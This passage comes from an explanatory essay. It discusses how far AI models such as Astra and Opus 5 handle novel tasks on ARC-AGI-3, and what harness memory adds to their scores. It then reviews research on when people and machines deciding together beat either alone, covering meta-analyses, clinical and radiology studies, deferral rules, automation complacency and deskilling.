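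Another explanation is that the models have become familiar with this type of game. Each game has new rules, but the same habits help in all of them, such as testing every control and watching what moves. A developer who knows the format can train a model on thousands of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, though nobody outside the company knows whether it trained the model this way.

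Results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games, give this explanation some support. Opus 5 clearly beat Fable 5, another Anthropic model, on ARC-AGI-3, but the two did about equally well on Witness. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. But this is one person's test, and it concerns Opus 5 rather than Astra.

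Alberto observes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on the first two versions of ARC-AGI and 7.8% on the third. This drop is further evidence that the system cannot handle every unfamiliar task. But the third version also changed the scoring and required memory across hundreds of moves, so unfamiliarity may account for only part of the drop.

How much the model remembers between moves depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps any notes it chooses to write but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness keeps that reasoning and condenses older parts of a long session. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even when set to use no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7% at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*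 cites this difference as evidence that the harness produced the near-perfect score.

Whether that counts against the model depends on what the harness adds. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that test, people had already worked out how the known game functioned. Astra's harness contains no such knowledge and only keeps the model from forgetting, which human players don't have to worry about either. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings open to all users and rejects harnesses built for the test.

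The model must contribute too, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar memory settings, though this comparison is rough. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold gain, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, reports that the right harness can raise Opus 5 from its official score of about 30% to 99.95%, but this is the vendor's own figure.

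### What to expect from a car

If models like Astra can handle novelty in general, a car using one should cope with its first hand-painted diversion board about as well as its hundredth. It should also have stayed behind the police on Interstate 280, even with no earlier example of a traffic break.

If a car's model is familiar with only certain kinds of novelty, the car will do well on the strange scenes that engineers have already collected and fail on other kinds. Each update will then fix one kind of failure and leave another. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes looks somewhat like this, as does KataGo's trouble with one ring of stones after another, although Waymo's filings don't show whether its cars use a comparable model.

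If much of a model's performance comes from its set-up, the same model could succeed or fail at the junction of 8 May depending on whether the car's software kept the officer's order in memory after he disappeared from view. Better memory would help in many unfamiliar scenes, but not if the car had misunderstood the order.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Researchers could separate them by keeping some kinds of road scene secret, using each kind only once, and running the same model with and without memory. A large gap between the secret and published kinds would point to familiarity, and one between the runs with and without memory would point to memory.

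Even a model that passed ARC-AGI-3 would face two difficulties on the road that the benchmark doesn't test. A player can find out what a button does by pressing it, which uses one action, but a car can't safely find out how deep a flood is by driving into it. Every ARC-AGI-3 game is also new by design, so a model can start exploring at once, whereas a driving system has to detect the one unusual scene among thousands of ordinary ones. KataGo did not detect anything unusual about the ring and kept predicting a win until it was too late to save the ring.

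## When a person and a machine decide together

Experiments have found that, on average, a person and a machine deciding together do not beat the better of the two alone. Pairing them seems an obvious remedy for failures like KataGo's, because if they are good at different cases, the pair should beat either one alone.

### A hundred experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and machines performed alone and together. The results came in different units, so the researchers converted them to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

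The pairs scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the machine, whichever had done better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). If only accuracy mattered, it would usually have been better to use the stronger of the two alone. That comparison is strict, because someone choosing in advance has to know which one is stronger.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
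|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than machine alone | +0.46 |
| Machine better than person alone | −0.54 |

The last two rows differ most. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the machine's answer and then made the final decision, so the outcome depended on how well people could tell good advice from bad. One research group used the same set-up for several tasks. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 90%. With hotel reviews that might be fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The people reading hotel reviews did little better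 than chance, so they had almost no basis for spotting the machine's mistakes.

Most of these machines were simpler than today's models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI using almost entirely different experiments. They again found that pairs did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the 420 papers didn't test the machine alone. Without eight outliers, it falls to 0.20.

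AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so an undetected error could affect the estimate. But the result is close to that of the 2024 analysis, which people carried out in the usual way.

### Who corrects whom

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when a pair beats both of its members. Suppose a doctor writes down her own diagnosis, then sees the machine's, and then gives a final answer. If the two agree, she keeps the answer. The pair's score then depends only on what she does when they disagree:

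pair's correct answers − machine's correct answers = times she rightly kept her answer − times she wrongly kept it

pair's correct answers − doctor's correct answers = times she rightly gave way − times she wrongly gave way

Both differences have to be positive. The first line is the test that the bail judges' overrides had to pass, and the second applies the same test to the machine's influence on her. Neither line includes her overall accuracy or the machine's, although both affect how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

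Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven clinical studies that had recorded all three answers.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Rightly kept own answer | Wrongly kept own answer | Wrongly gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | 21 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | 75 |
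| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | 61 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | 141 |
| Endoscopy, bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | 540 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | 5 |

In the last three studies, the pair did better than either the clinician or the machine alone. These are the same three studies in which clinicians were more accurate than the machine, which matches the meta-analysis. The large gain on spine X-rays comes from a small study, in which clinicians sometimes changed their answer even though it matched the machine's.

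In the four studies that were failures, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by trusting the machine too little. They stuck to a wrong answer against correct advice 1,339 times, and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 169 times. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, instead propose a "dominance trap", in which people come to rely too much on a strong machine and are discouraged from correcting it.

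This is partly arithmetic, since a more accurate machine is right in more of the disagreements and ignoring it leads to more errors. Clinicians may also have been reluctant to change their answers because they had committed to them before seeing the advice. In five of the seven studies the machine was simulated, so clinicians might treat a real one differently.

### Different errors, similar accuracy

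Suppose a person and a machine each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. If they get the same 100 wrong, they never disagree, and working together can't help. If their errors are unrelated, both get only about 10 cases wrong, and on another 180 exactly one of them is right. A referee who picked the right one in 90% of those disagreements would reduce the errors from 100 to 28.

Suppose the machine fails on 20 cases and the person on 200, again with unrelated errors. They disagree on 212 cases, and the machine is right in 196 of them. The same referee would end up with about 25 errors, five more than the machine makes alone. The person could correct 16 of the machine's 20 errors, but nobody can identify those 16 reliably enough to make consulting the person worthwhile.

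Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured both effects. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image networks sorted the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers, so the results show how well a pair can do with a good formula and don't depend on whether people take advice well.

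The model estimated the correlation between two deciders' scores across pictures. It was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 for a person and a network. Two people tend to find the same pictures difficult, while a network often fails on different ones.

Two people together generally beat one, so Steyvers and colleagues used a stricter test than the usual definition of complementarity. They asked whether a person and a network together could beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. That happened only within a fairly narrow range, where the person and the network were about equally accurate. AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, sometimes helped a person less than a second person would have. The range would be wider, though still limited, if the errors of people and networks were completely unrelated. Within the range, a network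 that is somewhat less accurate than a person can still help her more than another person would.

Confidence ratings made the combination much more accurate because they help determine which answer to use when the person and the machine disagree. On the most distorted pictures, a formula that used only the two answers was right 63.6% of the time, and adding both deciders' confidence raised this to 72.2%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives the same two requirements for teams of people and language models: their errors must differ, and each must tend to be more confident when it is right.

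The German sign contest met the first of these conditions, although the committee and the best person both misread an estimated nine or so pictures. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

### Radiologists and a machine that reads X-rays

A person who knows something the machine doesn't should be a good partner for it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

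The radiologists diagnosed past patients of Stanford's hospital from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw predictions from CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The network uses only the image, but the history can help explain what the image shows. For example, a pale patch on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely, and the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

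Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so the researchers compared each radiologist's own performance across four experimental setups. Some radiologists diagnosed every patient four times, once in each setup, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget their earlier predictions. Because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

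The CheXpert network alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a formula that made the best use of both the network's and the radiologist's estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of them. The clinical history reduced radiologists' average error by 4%. But seeing the network's predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the predictions. The predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when they gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced it when they gave an intermediate one.

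More information shouldn't make anyone's decisions worse, unless they misuse it. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists updated their estimates with a formula that can be written in odds:

new odds = (own odds)^d × (weight of the machine's evidence)^b

The weight is how many times more likely the machine's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if she did not. For someone who combines the evidence perfectly, b and d are both 1, and the weight includes only what the machine adds to what she already knows. The researchers estimated d at 0.88 and b at 0.26, so the radiologists gave the machine far too little influence. The radiologists also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

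An invented case shows how these mistakes combine. One patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 40%, which multiplies the odds by six. The machine also gives 40%, based on the same shadow, so its prediction adds no information and she should stay at 40%. If she treated it as fresh evidence and gave it full weight, she would multiply the odds by six again and reach 80%. With the weights that the researchers estimated, she ends at about 53%. She gives the machine's prediction too little weight but still moves too far, because she counts the same shadow twice.

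Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the machine too little weight would be harmless by itself, because the person would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the same mistake mathematically, and also separates what a machine adds to a person's knowledge from the distortion caused by how the person uses the machine.

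The researchers then calculated how a hospital should assign its cases. For each prediction the machine might make, they compared three options: let the machine decide, let a radiologist decide without seeing the prediction, or let her decide with it. The best option has the lowest

total cost = (price of a missed diagnosis × expected errors, measured in missed diagnoses) + cost of the radiologist's time

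For most patients, it was best to have either the machine or a radiologist decide alone. Few were best served by a radiologist who could see the machine's prediction, because a radiologist's time adds little when that prediction is confident, and radiologists do better without it when it is uncertain. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would benefit from having them see the prediction, so training might make this arrangement the best one more often.

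This assignment is calculated from the experimental data, and no hospital has tried it as part of the study. The radiologists' results also varied a good deal around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the machine's help.

### Learning which cases to pass on

The simplest way to divide cases is to pass one to a person whenever the machine's confidence falls below a cut-off. This rule ignores whether the person would do any better. A photograph too blurred for the machine may be too blurred for her as well, and passing it on would only take up her time. A better rule passes on a case only if she is expected to outperform the machine by enough to justify asking her. To learn this rule, engineers need records of what people decided in similar cases.

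Engineers normally train a model to be as accurate as possible alone and decide afterwards when it should ask a person for help. In *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), Bryan Wilder, Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar instead trained the model and the rule for asking for help together, to minimise the errors of the whole team. This joint training focuses the model on cases people find hard, even if it does worse on cases a person would get right anyway. The researchers tested the method on classifying galaxies and detecting breast cancer in tissue samples, and the combinations beat both people and machines alone.

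Some newer methods use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A person can then choose from the list. Campagner and colleagues, who survey these methods, cite a proof that finding the best division of work between person and machine is computationally infeasible in general, so engineers have to use approximations.

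All these methods learn from past cases, and atypical cases have the fewest past examples. A component that has learned to refer blurred signs and unusual cones to a person may not refer a hand-painted board.

The example of 10,000 decisions shows how much depends on the detector. The machine gets 0.5% of the 9,900 familiar cases and 40% of the 100 atypical ones wrong, while the person gets 2% and 10% wrong. Suppose the detector passes 60% of the atypical cases to the person, but also 5% of the familiar ones. The person then gets 60 atypical cases and 495 familiar ones.

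| Cases | Who decides | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, kept | Machine | 9,405 | 47 |
| Familiar, passed on | Person | 495 | 10 |
| Atypical, kept | Machine | 40 | 16 |
| Atypical, passed on | Person | 60 | 6 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 79 |

The machine alone makes about 90 errors, and a perfect division of cases between the person and the machine would leave 60. This detector catches more than half of the atypical cases and rarely sends the person a familiar one, yet it achieves only about a third of the possible reduction in errors. Most of the shortfall comes from the 40 atypical cases it misses.

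False alarms, where familiar cases are flagged as atypical and passed to the person, can cancel the remaining gain. Passing on the 60 atypical cases prevents 18 errors, but each familiar case passed on adds 0.015 errors on average. The gain is gone after 1,200 false alarms, or about 12% of all familiar cases. At that point, atypical cases make up about 4.8% of the cases the person receives, the same share at which the person and the machine made equally many errors in the original example.

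### What happens to the person

These calculations assume that the person handles atypical cases as well when backing up a machine as when working alone. There are several reasons to doubt that.

A person supervising a machine may stop paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross its path. Uber had put a trained operator behind the wheel to deal with such failures. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The board called this a typical effect of automation complacency, and also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it.

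Supervising a machine gets harder as the machine gets better. An operator who has to step in every ten minutes has a reason to keep watching, but one who has to step in once a year learns over thousands of hours that watching achieves nothing. When she does have to step in, the case is likely to be an unusual one that she has to understand within seconds.

A person may also trust the machine too much. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people started to mirror a machine's answers, even when those were wrong. In a study of bowel growths, endoscopists switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one 540 times. They also accepted 827 useful corrections, so they did better overall, but that doesn't protect the patients whose correct diagnosis was replaced with a wrong one.

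In the example of 10,000 decisions, a little carelessness would wipe out the gain. About eight in nine of the cases that reach the person are familiar, and the machine would have got nearly all of them right. If that experience makes her careless and her error rate on atypical cases rises from 10% to about 28%, the team makes as many errors as the machine alone.

People who work with a machine may gradually lose skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of cases in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the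 workload may have changed too. But if the system caused the drop, the doctors had become worse at finding growths on their own, which they would have to do whenever it failed.

Crootof and colleagues have a more general objection to dividing work by a list of strengths: a person and a machine together form a new system, whose abilities are not simply theirs added together. A system meant to combine the machine's speed with the person's flexible judgement can lose both, because the machine has to wait for approval and the person may have only ten seconds, a small screen and an "accept" button.

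The X-ray experiment is good evidence for this objection. It confirmed the strengths that anyone would have used to divide the work, which were the network's accuracy and the radiologists' knowledge of the patient. Yet giving the radiologists the network's predictions brought no improvement on average. Joint systems may still work, but someone has to test the person and the machine together, because separate tests can't predict the result.

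### Designing the work differently

Supporters of joint systems can reply that most experiments tested only one arrangement, in which a machine advises and a person decides. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments this could easily be chance. In their 2026 update, some division of labour was again associated with better results. That finding is suggestive at most, because the team tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

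What each side knows also matters. Hemmer and colleagues had people estimate house prices with advice from a model trained on tables of data. The people could also see a photograph of the house, and with the model's advice they beat both the model and people working alone. The radiologists had extra information too, but saw no such gain. One possible reason is that a photograph of a house overlaps little with a table of figures, while the radiologists and CheXpert read the same X-ray, which made it easy to count the same evidence twice. In a second experiment, on classifying pictures, Hemmer and colleagues also found a gain when the person and the model had different abilities.

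There is weaker evidence that changing what appears on the screen helps. Campagner and colleagues recommend showing how reliable the machine is on the case at hand, or offering alternative diagnoses, so that the person has something to check. They warn that a fluent explanation may simply persuade her. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this doesn't show that they help a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone.

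Design can protect skill as well, at least among learners. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high-school students one of two AI helpers while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had a helper. The other helper, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, improved practice even more and largely avoided the later loss. Experienced doctors may respond differently from students, and neither meta-analysis measured how months of working with a machine affect a person's skill.

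Dividing the cases avoids double counting, but it can leave the person short of practice on ordinary cases. A radiologist who reads only the X-rays that the machine is unsure about sees few ordinary chests, and she may need long experience of those to notice a strange one. A hospital could deliberately send her some routine cases, but this would increase errors. In the example of 10,000 decisions, 500 extra familiar cases would add between seven and eight errors, offsetting most of the about 11 errors that the detector had prevented.
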